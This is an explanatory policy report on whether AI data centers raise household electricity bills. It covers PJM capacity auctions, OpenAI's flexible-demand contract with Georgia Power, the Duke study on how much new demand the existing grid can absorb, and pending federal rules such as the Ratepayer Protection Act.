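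The likelihood of such a closure is uncertain. Climate XChange's *Electricity Affordability and Reliability* (2026) notes that grid upgrades may last 30 years while servers last two to five, and warns that the industry could become overbuilt if AI applications fail to make a profit. Comparing those lifespans is a little unfair, since a company can replace its servers without moving out of the building, and a site with a large grid connection is valuable to other developers. If a new tenant took over half the capacity in the example, it would pay half of the remaining cost. However, a glut of data centers would hurt many campuses at once, making replacement tenants hard to find.

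Utilities and regulators dealt with stranded costs when states were opening their electricity markets to competition. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) cites a definition from that period, which describes them as costs a utility could have recovered under regulation but could not recover at lower competitive prices. A data center's closure would strand costs for a different reason, but the utility would again try to recover them from its remaining customers.

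### Where demand grew, prices often fell

The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills can seem contradictory. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, have compared changes in states' electricity use with changes in their retail prices. The laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) reports that prices historically tended to fall in states where demand grew and to rise where it shrank. States with a lot of data center demand did not seem to be exceptions.

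The likely reason is that much of a utility's cost is fixed. If a utility collects $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, its average price is 10 cents. A campus that adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours and $100 million in costs lowers the average to about 9.2 cents, because it helps pay for lines and offices that already exist. If it adds $300 million in costs, the average rises to about 10.8 cents. The campus lowers the average as long as the kilowatt-hours it adds cost less than 10 cents each on average. The researchers found that in recent years most of the growth in costs came from transmission and distribution, while extra supply was relatively cheap. Under those conditions, a new customer is more likely to lower the average.

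Comparing states gives only limited evidence that demand from large users lowers prices. Low prices may also have attracted the demand, since companies that use a lot of power prefer places where it is cheap and plentiful. A statewide average can also hide a shift of costs from one group to another. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a July update, extends the data through 2025. According to Utility Dive's (2026) coverage of the update, residential prices have risen 33% since 2019, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones. Homes depend more on local distribution lines, and the cost of those lines would have raised household prices faster in any case, so the gap doesn't prove that households are subsidizing data centers.

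Adjusted for inflation, the average price across all customers was 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019. Nearly all of that increase came between 2024 and 2025, when the price rose 2.6%. The researchers warn that past trends may be a poor guide to the future, citing recent events in PJM.

### What data centers added to costs in PJM

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It has stayed above $300 in the three auctions since, even with temporary price caps, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The caps saved buyers an estimated $13.1 billion over two auctions, Utility Dive reports.

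Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of the cost comes from data centers by comparing what each auction cost with what it would have cost without existing and forecast data center demand. For the most recent auction, which covers the year from June 2028, its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion to data centers, or 38%. Over four auctions, the total attributed to data centers is $29.4 billion, or 46%. PJM's forecast of data center demand grew from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts over the same auctions.

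Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, said this cost was "being imposed on all customers" and that data centers were not paying it themselves (Industrial Info Resources, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*). But data centers would pay some of it, because they buy capacity at the same price as everyone else. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in the auction (PJM, 2026). If data centers pay for roughly 15% of that, in line with their share of demand, they would contribute about $2.5 billion. The increase for all other customers would then be closer to $4 billion than $6.3 billion. Other customers would pay more than that if some of the forecast data centers never opened, because PJM would already have bought capacity to serve them.

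The auction total also overstates what customers pay. Power Magazine reports PJM's point that the auction price doesn't apply to capacity that some utilities supply themselves or buy under separate contracts. But the monitor's estimate is too low in another respect, because it leaves out any effect data centers have on energy prices or transmission (Utility Dive, 2026).

For the first half of 2026, the monitor put the total wholesale cost of power at $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Without the effect of data centers on capacity charges, it would have been $103.40. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month uses one megawatt-hour, so the difference would come to about $11 a month if its supplier passed on the cost evenly. The data center effect explains only part of the recent rise. Total wholesale costs were $38 per megawatt-hour higher than in the first half of 2025, and energy accounted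 for more than $23 of the increase. In January, energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its price in most months of the spring. Weather and fuel prices can move the energy price sharply from year to year, even without new data centers.

### Why the findings differ

The laboratory's researchers measure the average price of delivered electricity in each state over several years, while the market monitor measures one part of the wholesale cost in one region. A campus could raise the capacity price and still lower the average charge for wires, and a household would see only the sum of the two.

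The monitor estimates what would have happened in the same auction without the data centers. This comes closer to testing cause than a correlation between states does, but it assumes the supply of power plants would have been the same. Without the data center boom, owners might have closed some old plants, so the capacity price would have fallen less than the calculation implies.

Timing probably matters most. Spare supply was cheap for much of the period the laboratory studied, and its data end in December 2025, only seven months after the first of the high capacity prices took effect. In PJM, new supply has since failed to keep up with demand. Power Magazine reports that the latest auction had to cover a forecast peak about 2,000 megawatts higher than the previous one, but attracted only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity. One reason, according to New Jersey's investigation, is that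 investors don't know how much data center demand will arrive, and PJM is still considering major changes to the market. When supply can't grow, extra demand raises the price for everyone, so an average from years of spare capacity is a poor guide to the effect of new demand.

Georgia is outside PJM and has no comparable capacity auction. Its main utility, Georgia Power, owns power plants and recovers their cost through regulated prices, so new customers can help pay for them in the way the laboratory's research describes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's announcement, reports that Georgia Power expects its agreements with large customers, together with expected growth, to save other customers about $950 million a year from 2029. A typical household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would benefit by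 at least $15. OpenAI's planned campus is part of that portfolio. The $15 is a projection that depends on the campuses opening at the expected size and the new plants costing no more than Georgia Power expects.

### Doubts about special terms

Critics of special tariffs and contracts worry about the utility's incentives. Because a utility profits from building, it may welcome a very large customer even if the customer's plans are shaky. It may also offer the campus a low price to win its business, then later ask the commission to let it recover the shortfall from households, which can't switch utilities. When a utility negotiates a confidential price with one customer, outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. Martucci reports that people involved in these efforts see the utility profit model as one complication.

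The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposes the minimum charge. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), it complains that AEP and the commission provided no analysis to show that the Ohio tariff would protect other customers. Its expert witness testified that the tariff could instead "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association also cites an earnings call in which AEP linked higher revenue to the minimums in its contracts. The commission's chair, Jenifer French, however, called the settlement "a well-balanced package".

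The manufacturers have an interest in the outcome, as AEP does, but their concern is plausible. Guaranteed revenue from data centers makes it safer for a utility to build more, and some of what it builds will be shared transmission that manufacturers also pay for. The minimum charge protects manufacturers if a campus uses less power than it promised, but a commission has to determine separately whether the utility needs to build so much. It can do that by examining the demand forecast and construction plans before it approves the spending.

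A commission that wanted to act on the blueprint would need not only a rule that each campus must pay its costs, but also a published method for dividing costs among customer classes and a check of the results against actual bills every few years. The public could then test a utility's forecast of savings, such as Georgia Power's.

### The cost that needs a different regulator

In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. According to Utility Dive, Bowring believes the companies can't keep that pledge in PJM under its current auction rules.

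Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. They would first contract for their own power plants. For those that couldn't, PJM would hold a separate auction and buy capacity under 15-year contracts. Households would no longer compete with data centers for the same limited supply, or pay for capacity that a canceled project never used. The data centers would make a long commitment at a price that might be much higher than today's. The proposal charges customers for the costs they cause more fully than any retail tariff can, and would also give investors in new plants the certainty that New Jersey found lacking.

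A state commission can't order such an auction. PJM would have to propose it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would have to approve it. OpenAI's promise to pay its own way in Pike County, Ohio, which lies inside PJM, therefore depends on PJM's auction rules as well as on its contract with a utility. Under the existing rules, the surest way for a campus there to avoid raising its neighbors' bills is to bring new supply or to need less power when supplies are tight.

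## Connecting campuses that can cut their demand, and adding supply

The blueprint asks for easier access to "flexible connections", which may connect a campus to the grid sooner but oblige it to use less power when supplies are tight. It also asks Congress to help add supply, because even a very flexible campus needs power for most of the year.

### Why a few hours decide what a utility builds

Utilities can store only a small part of the electricity they sell, so they need enough power plants and lines for the busiest hour of the year, plus a reserve for breakdowns. Much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time.

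Suppose a region has 10,000 megawatts of power plants. Demand reaches that level on the hottest afternoon but exceeds 9,000 megawatts for only 60 hours a year. Leaving reserves aside, a new 1,000-megawatt campus that runs constantly requires another 1,000 megawatts of plants, while one that can shut down completely for those 60 hours requires none. If the campus can cut only a third of its demand, the region still needs about 670 megawatts more.

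Being able to cut demand can also shorten a campus's wait for a connection. Before a utility agrees to serve a campus, its engineers check whether the grid could meet the campus's full demand in the worst hour. If it couldn't, the campus waits for new plants or lines, often for years. If the campus accepts a lower limit in the worst hours, the engineers can test that limit instead, and they may find that little needs to be built first. The limit can last until the new equipment is ready or for the whole contract. Either way, the campus's own substation has to carry its full demand on ordinary days, so flexibility saves little on the direct connection.

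### Ways to cut demand, and what they cost

The cheapest way for a campus to cut its demand may be to reduce the computing it does on site. An operator can pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy, send users' requests to a campus in another region, or limit the power each chip draws. Training is easier to delay than requests that people are waiting on.

The main cost of cutting demand is that expensive hardware does less work. Suppose the buildings and servers that use 1,000 megawatts cost $35 billion and last five years. Each idle hour then wastes about $800,000, or $40 million for 50 hours a year. A battery that could supply the same power for four hours would cost $1 billion at $250 per kilowatt-hour, or about $67 million a year over 15 years. On these assumptions, idling is cheaper than the battery up to roughly 85 hours a year. But in a cold snap, the battery would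 run out after four hours and need spare power to recharge before the next morning.

On-site generators let the computers run at full speed while the campus takes less power from the grid. Ahmed Saeed of Georgia Tech told residents at an information session that diesel is the most common form of backup, according to the Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers*. He warned that using generators beyond their backup role brings more air pollution and noise to nearby communities. Federal standards allow large emergency diesel engines to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. If such engines supplied 1,000 megawatts for 50 hours a year, they could release 320 metric tons of these gases, much of it on hot afternoons when they readily form smog. A flexibility rule that counted only power drawn from the grid would reward running diesel generators as much as slowing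 the computers. States could avoid this by giving faster connections only to campuses that make their cuts without diesel.

At the same session, Effingham County's manager, Tim Callanan, said OpenAI planned to use batteries on its Georgia campus instead of diesel generators. Another Georgia Tech panelist, Akanksha Menon, cautioned that batteries suit short-term use and may not be practical as the only backup for a site that needs hundreds of megawatts. If OpenAI uses the same batteries for backup and for demand cuts, they would also have no charge left for an outage that came right after a four-hour cut.

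### The Georgia Power agreement

OpenAI's main example of flexibility is the Effingham County campus near Savannah, which it calls Project Camellia. Georgia Power (2026) announced that the campus would need about 3,200 megawatts and that OpenAI had agreed to cut up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, under a 25-year contract. The power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), so the full arrangement will not be in operation for several years.

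At full load, the campus would use about 28 million megawatt-hours a year. A 1,000-megawatt cut is 31% of its demand. If the utility called for the whole cut for 50 hours a year, the lost energy would be small:

1,000 megawatts × 50 hours = 50,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.18% of annual use

The 50 hours are only an illustration. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reports that Georgia Power can reduce the supply at its discretion when the grid is under stress. But Georgia Power redacted the entire contract as a trade secret, so the public can't find out how long a cut may last, how many the utility may order in a year, how much warning it has to give or what OpenAI would pay for failing to comply. The redaction also hides whether OpenAI gets a discount for accepting interruptions, as customers who accept them often do.

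A utility spokesman, Joshua Peacock, told the newspaper that disclosure would hurt both companies' competitiveness and eventually ratepayers. This could justify withholding the price, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the number of hours or the penalty, which other customers would need to judge how much the promise is worth.

Georgia Power says the agreement will let it invest in fewer new power plants. The full cut in demand is larger than the output of the gas turbine, about 800 megawatts, that the utility plans at Plant McIntosh in the same county. Even after that cut, the campus would draw 2,200 megawatts, nearly the output of three such turbines. The utility also plans a new substation and a 500-kilovolt line for the project. It has not said that the agreement will let the campus connect earlier, so Georgia is better evidence that flexibility can replace some power plants than that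 it can shorten the wait for a connection.

### How Georgia approved the contract

The Georgia Public Service Commission's staff reviews Georgia Power's contracts with customers of 100 megawatts or more. *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026) reports that on August 13, Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, said his staff would object to the OpenAI contract unless Georgia Power agreed to changes. It would have been the staff's first objection under rules the commission adopted in 2025. Georgia Power extended the deadline, and on August 26 the staff and the utility signed a joint statement approving the contract, about an hour before the new deadline.

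*Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) describes two main protections in the statement. Georgia Power promised not to collect the lost revenue from other ratepayers if OpenAI or another data center ends its contract early, and to tell the commission about any such cancellation within 15 days. The utility also pledged the $15 monthly benefit for households here, as "downward pressure" on bills from 2029 to 2031, up from an earlier $8.50. The $15 is measured against what bills would have been without the data centers, so bills could still rise. If base rates would otherwise have added $20 to a monthly bill, the household would pay $5 more. Nobody can observe that baseline, so the commission will have to check the utility's calculation.

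Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch said the statement was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let costs reach other customers. Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, asked what would protect customers if the campus left or used less power and Georgia Power couldn't find a replacement. Her comments appear in Winckler's press release, *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, which also complains that the elected commissioners never voted on the deal. The promise about early termination answers part of Shober's question, but it doesn't clearly cover a campus that keeps its contract and needs much less power than planned.

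Commissioner Peter Hubbard, a Democrat, thought the contract deserved more scrutiny but liked the flexibility provision, which he said belonged in "frankly every contract" for a data center. His influence will grow in January, when Democrats will hold three of the commission's five seats, their first majority in 30 years, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). They plan to look closely at the utility's next requests for power plants and rate changes. Those cases would be a good opportunity to test whether the 1,000 megawatts has reduced what Georgia Power needs to build.

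### How much demand the existing grid could absorb

The best-known estimate of what flexibility could achieve nationally comes from Duke University. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant amount of new demand to every hour, requiring the new customers to cut any demand that would push the total above the region's past summer or winter peak.

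| Share of annual use the new customers give up | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The 76 gigawatts of new demand in the first row equal about a tenth of national peak demand and would require cuts in 85 hours of the year. In 88% of those hours, at least half the new demand keeps running. Going from 76 to 126 gigawatts adds two-thirds more demand but more than quadruples the number of hours with cuts, because every new campus uses up some of the same spare capacity. The first flexible campuses in a region therefore get better terms than later ones, unless their contracts let the utility require cuts more often.

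The Duke researchers called their result a first-order estimate. They left out transmission limits, so a region could have enough spare power plants but be unable to deliver the power to a particular campus. They also assumed that the plants that met past peaks would be available all year, although owners close many of them for maintenance in spring and fall, when demand is low. Adding a lot of constant demand would leave fewer low-demand weeks for that maintenance.

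The Duke method lets new demand fall to zero in the tightest hour, but OpenAI has agreed to cut its demand in Georgia only to 2,200 megawatts. So although the agreement's 0.18% is less than any figure in the table, a region that relied on contracts like it would still need new supply for the remaining two-thirds of each campus. The study also found room for only about 8 gigawatts in Southern Company's territory, which includes Georgia Power, if new customers gave up 0.5% of their use. Laura Taylor of Georgia Tech told the Effingham session that Georgia Power had already announced contracts with 32 large customers that would need more than 15 gigawatts.

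### From small trials to a national program

Field trials suggest that AI data centers can adjust their power use in response to signals from the grid. In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI tested its system on 256 AI chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, in cooperation with Nvidia and the local utility. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The software slowed or paused the jobs that could wait and left the urgent ones alone. Google went beyond trials in August 2025, when it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine-learning work when those utilities need to lower demand.

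The Phoenix test is good evidence that the method works, but we can infer little from it about a campus the size of OpenAI's. The cluster cut its demand by about 64 kilowatts, assuming roughly a kilowatt per chip, the figure Menon gave in Effingham. OpenAI has promised a cut more than 15,000 times as large, from a campus whose mix of work nobody yet knows. During a heat wave, a site that mostly trains models could pause a third of its computing more easily than one that serves millions of users, who would still expect their software to respond.

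On November 2, 2026, three days before the blueprint appeared, OpenAI announced that it would seek similar arrangements elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* describes a national effort to make its future campuses "a resource that utilities can call on". *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the program applies to US campuses that OpenAI develops directly. For each campus, OpenAI and the utility will agree how much demand it can cut, how quickly and for how long. Those are the right terms to settle. OpenAI says it will announce details as it completes the arrangements, but so far only the Georgia campus has a figure for how much demand it can cut.

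John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that the industry's view of reliability had changed. About a year earlier, he had heard another large company defend the "five nines", the idea that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. An operator that had promised five nines to every customer could hardly have agreed to slow a third of a campus's computers for 50 hours, even though the campus would stay online.

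### Doubts about relying on flexible campuses

A grid operator can avoid building a power plant only if it is certain that the campus will cut its demand when needed. Plants take years to build, so if a campus fails to respond in an emergency, it is too late to replace the missing supply. A utility that can cut the power itself has more certainty than one that has to ask. Public descriptions of the Georgia agreement differ on which applies. Georgia Power says it will be able to reduce the energy it delivers, while Taylor described the utility asking OpenAI to power down. If Taylor's description is closer to the contract, the utility's certainty depends heavily on the penalty for not complying, which is secret.

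Cutting demand too fast can also push a grid's voltage and frequency too high. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup systems almost at once, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, investigated the drop because of this risk. OpenAI would need to cut and restore its 1,000 megawatts of demand gradually, on a schedule the grid operator knows in advance.

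Regulators disagree about whether flexibility should be voluntary. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to be ready to have their supply cut during a grid emergency, but the governor still paused new connections the following year. PJM considered mandatory limits on new large customers in 2025 but backed off after data center companies and others objected. The blueprint appears to seek an offer of faster connection, which attracts the campuses that can cut their demand most cheaply. A mandate also covers campuses that would rather pay to stay on, and it protects households better when several large customers arrive together. Geman reports that a Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states impose such limits as a condition of grid service.

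According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that flexibility cannot replace investment in new supply and transmission. The blueprint's two requests to Congress address that investment.

### Faster transmission upgrades

A new high-voltage line between states often takes ten years or more, and most of that time passes before construction starts. The developer first needs a plan that shows the line is worth building, then permits from every state on the route and an agreement about which customers pay. In 2024, federal regulators ordered transmission planners to look at least 20 years ahead, which helps with the planning but not with the permits.

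Congress has given the federal government a narrow way around a state's refusal to approve a power line. Under a 2005 law that Congress strengthened in 2021, the Department of Energy can designate a corridor of national interest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can then approve a line there if a state rejects it or takes more than a year to decide. As of the end of 2025, the commission had not approved any lines this way. Interstate gas pipelines face a simpler process, because the commission can approve the whole route itself.

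In 2024, OpenAI asked for bigger changes than the blueprint does, proposing a National Transmission Highway Act, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting*. It compared the idea with the 1956 law behind the interstate highways. The blueprint asks for faster transmission upgrades, according to EconoTimes. Replacing the wires on an existing line can be much quicker than building a new one, because the utility already has the land. Congress could speed up such upgrades by shortening federal reviews, where they apply, without taking any power from the states. New interstate lines would need a more contested change, a federal permit like the one for pipelines.

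Either reform would help most where a campus's supply depends on power from another state. A region that can import more power at its peak has less need to cut anyone's demand, and its neighbors often peak at a different hour. The effect on Effingham County would probably be small. Georgia Power plans about 1,000 miles of new lines and is arranging to import power at peak times from Alabama and Mississippi utilities owned by the same parent company, so it has fewer outside parties to persuade. Faster permits also don't settle who pays for a new line, so households could be billed for it sooner if it is built sooner.

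### Restored tax incentives for clean electricity

Granting the second request would reverse part of a law that Republicans passed in July 2025. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the owner of a new power plant that emits no greenhouse gases could claim a tax credit, typically 30% of the investment for projects that met wage and training rules, or a payment for each kilowatt-hour over ten years. The credits were to last at least until the early 2030s, but the 2025 law ended them much sooner for wind and solar. Wind and solar projects that had not begun construction by July 4, 2026 must start operating by the end of 2027 to qualify.

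Large projects that missed the July deadline will struggle to meet the later one, so developers planning a solar farm now mostly have to do without the credit. For a $1.2 billion farm, that means losing $360 million. Batteries, nuclear reactors and geothermal plants can still get the full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, subject to new restrictions on Chinese and certain other foreign suppliers.

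Restoring the old rules would therefore help wind and solar most, and these can usually be ready sooner than a nuclear plant. It would help less at peak hours, because solar panels produce nothing before dawn on a freezing morning and batteries already have a tax credit. The benefit would come during the rest of the year, when cheap solar power could replace gas and leave more energy to charge those batteries. "Expanded" incentives could go further by including a tax credit for large transmission lines, which Congress considered in 2021 but left out of the 2022 law. That credit would serve both of OpenAI's requests.

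The credits would cost the Treasury a lot, and a growing share of the clean power they support would go to data centers. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise to pay the full cost of its electricity. If a campus buys power from a solar farm with a 30% credit, taxpayers subsidize that power, even though the campus's neighbors don't subsidize it through their electricity bills. The subsidy can reasonably be defended because the credit is open to any buyer's supplier and the country gets cleaner air and lower emissions in return. Congress could also keep the credit for everyone and require the largest customers to bring additional clean supply, so that public money didn't simply help them outbid other buyers for the same plants.

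## How the blueprint compares with pending energy-cost rules

By the time OpenAI published the blueprint, the House had already passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs, the White House had a pledge on the same subject with hundreds of signers, federal regulators had told grid operators to revisit their rules, and Florida had a law in force. These measures are largely based on the same principle, that a big customer should pay the costs it causes, but they differ in how much they require.

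### The White House pledge

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge began in March 2026 with Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Merino (2026) reports in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* that the White House held a second signing event on July 23 to add nearly 200 more participants, including governors and utilities.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) overstates its force in saying it "would require" operators to cover their facilities' electricity costs. A household whose bill rises can't sue a company for breaking the pledge, and the pledge doesn't bind developers that never signed it.

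The July signers could still make a difference, because they have powers that technology companies lack. A utility drafts the rates it files with the state commission, so it can write the pledge into a large-load tariff. A governor can propose legislation and in most states appoints the commissioners. But neither can change PJM's auction rules, and the market monitor doubts that companies can keep the pledge under those rules.

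### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The bill closest to the blueprint is the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved it 52 to 0 on July 21, two days before the White House event, and the full House passed it on September 16. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) describes the two efforts as parallel tracks.

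The committee's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), sets out a federal standard with two parts:

- A utility's rates must recover from a large-load customer the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or distribution equipment needed to serve it, even if the customer ends its contract or stops buying power.
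- Before the utility builds any of this, the customer must provide financial assurance or a payment that covers the cost.

The standard applies to data centers that need at least 100 megawatts at one site and that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law. It would therefore not cover OpenAI's Georgia contract, which the state approved in August.

The act would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which lists standards that state commissions must consider but may decline to adopt. It therefore doesn't guarantee the result claimed by Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the committee, who said it "will ensure that data centers pay their own way" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026). A commission would have a year to begin and two years to finish. It would have to hold a hearing and explain its decision in writing, and consumer groups could take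 part. City-owned utilities and cooperatives would have to follow the same process. Congress used this method in 2021 to promote electric vehicle charging.

Even the duty to consider the standard has a large exception. A state can skip the process for a utility if, before the act becomes law, the state has adopted a comparable standard, its commission has held a proceeding on one, or its legislature has voted on one, even to reject it. Ohio could skip the process for AEP Ohio if the utility's tariff counts as comparable, although the tariff protects households less than the federal standard would. In the earlier example of a campus that closes after four years and leaves $400 million unpaid, terms like Ohio's left each household owing $336. Assurance for the full cost would leave households owing nothing, provided the utility could hold it until the campus had paid off the equipment.

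### What "full, incremental cost" leaves out

An incremental cost is the extra amount a utility spends because of one customer. Suppose a utility plans a $300 million power line for ordinary growth, but must instead build a $450 million line to serve a campus. The incremental cost is $150 million. If the campus uses two-thirds of the line, a commission that split the total cost by each customer's use would charge the campus $300 million. The "full" incremental cost is therefore all of the extra cost, which can be less than the campus's share based on use.

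The incremental method is fair if the utility would otherwise have built the smaller line. But the utility controls the baseline plan, and it has an incentive to attribute more of the project to ordinary growth when it wants to win a large customer. A commission that adopted the standard would need to examine that plan as closely as the data center's contract.

The standard also covers only upgrades, so the act wouldn't recover any increase that a new campus causes in PJM's capacity price.

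### A broad rule or one for data centers alone

The bill originally covered any customer of 100 megawatts or more. Committee leaders narrowed it to data centers shortly before the July vote (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, had backed the original version and objected that the new one singled out its members. Two manufacturing groups, the American Iron and Steel Institute and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America, endorsed the change. The House apparently kept the restriction, since the Center for Data Innovation was still objecting to it the day after the bill passed.

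According to EconoTimes, the blueprint's financial assurance proposal applies to large electricity customers in general. That puts OpenAI on the trade group's side of this dispute. A broad rule protects households better, but it also helps data center companies in the legislature, because the steel industry would then have reason to oppose strict terms too.

### Why the Senate blocked it

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a companion bill, the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (S. 5028, 2026), on July 16. It has the same stated aim as the House bill. Husted was facing a Democratic challenger, Sherrod Brown, who attacked him for supporting data centers.

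Husted sought quick passage of the House bill the day after it reached the Senate, but the Senate blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Republicans then gave the bill one of the Senate's last votes before the midterms, and Democrats blocked it again on September 30. Democrats called the bill political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). They had already complained that it was toothless.

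The complaint is mostly right. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, concluded that the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift to large-load tariffs that was already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). But a stricter bill would have to take a different form. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the 1978 law partly because it only required states to consider federal standards, and later decisions bar Congress from ordering states to adopt a regulation. Congress could instead set the rule itself and have a federal agency enforce it, which would take power away from state commissions. The Democrats who blocked the bill would then have to defend that loss of power to their own states' regulators.

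A weak law would have had some use in states that have done nothing. Two years of mandatory consideration would have put the question before their commissions and given consumer advocates a hearing at which to present evidence.

### Other bills in Congress

The SHIELD Act, H.R. 7066, would also amend the 1978 law. According to We Vote Project's *SHIELD Act*, the bill would set a standard for treating large industrial electricity users as a separate class of customer. A separate class makes it easier to see who is paying for what, but it doesn't determine how much the class should pay. Castor is also one of the bill's sponsors.

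Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican, proposed a much stricter bill in July that would make data centers get their energy and water from independent sources, Davidson reports. A campus with its own supply wouldn't compete with households for capacity, but it would probably burn a lot of gas on site and might have no grid connection as a backup. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, added a package of bills in September.

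The most advanced bill is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that the Senate passed 62 to 33 on November 19. According to *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), it would shorten the time it takes to start large energy projects and make sure data centers pay for the energy they use. It appears to be the Senate permitting bill that would let states make demand cuts a condition of grid service.

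Fifteen Democrats voted for the bill, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, and President Trump urged the Senate to pass it. Environmental groups oppose it because it limits court challenges and changes the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, said it would encourage more burning of fossil fuels. He and his colleague Ron Wyden tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands, but Republicans blocked votes on such amendments.

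This bill matches OpenAI's blueprint more closely than the Ratepayer Protection Act does, because it combines a cost rule with faster approval for transmission lines, which the blueprint also seeks from Congress. The AP story does not mention restoring tax credits for clean electricity, the blueprint's other federal request.

### What happens on January 3

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that both chambers haven't passed in identical form by then dies, and supporters have to reintroduce it and repeat every vote. The permitting bill could still become law if the House accepts the Senate's text. If the House amends it, the Senate has to vote again, and as of early December only four weeks remain, including the holidays. The House passed a narrower permitting bill last year, so its leaders may want changes.

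The Ratepayer Protection Act is harder to enact because the Senate has blocked it twice. The House passed it 417 to 3. That vote would have no formal force in January, but it suggests that the House could pass a new version quickly.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Many of their new members promised to restrict data centers, but the party has not agreed on a plan. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee and in line to lead it, supports both the Ratepayer Protection Act and a national moratorium. Davidson reported in July that many Democrats still disliked the idea of a moratorium. Merkley and Wyden want to use the new majority to promote solar and wind power and limit fossil fuels. Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chairs the Senate energy committee, said in June that data center energy bills were not a priority for his panel, but he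 will lose the chair.

Most bills will still need Trump's signature and 60 Senate votes, including some from Republicans. That gives a cost rule better prospects than clean-energy credits, because Trump has endorsed its principle and nearly every House Republican voted for it.

### The federal large-load proceeding

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can act without Congress. On October 23, 2025, the Department of Energy used a rarely invoked power to direct the commission to consider national standards for connecting large customers to the grid. The unsigned Compute Law Blog calls this the first federal attempt to set such standards. The department proposed that these customers pay for all the network upgrades assigned to them, and that connection requests be studied faster for customers willing to cut their demand. The blueprint's request for easier flexible connections closely resembles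 the proposal for faster studies.

State regulators objected that the federal government was intruding on their authority. A campus that connects directly to a high-voltage line involves both interstate transmission and retail service, so both levels of government can claim authority over it.

In June 2026 the commission ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for large users, according to Power Magazine. If an operator's answer is inadequate, the commission can require new rules. These would bind utilities and customers in the region, unlike a standard that states may decline. They can also cover costs that cross state lines, such as charges for a transmission line that serves data centers in a neighboring state.

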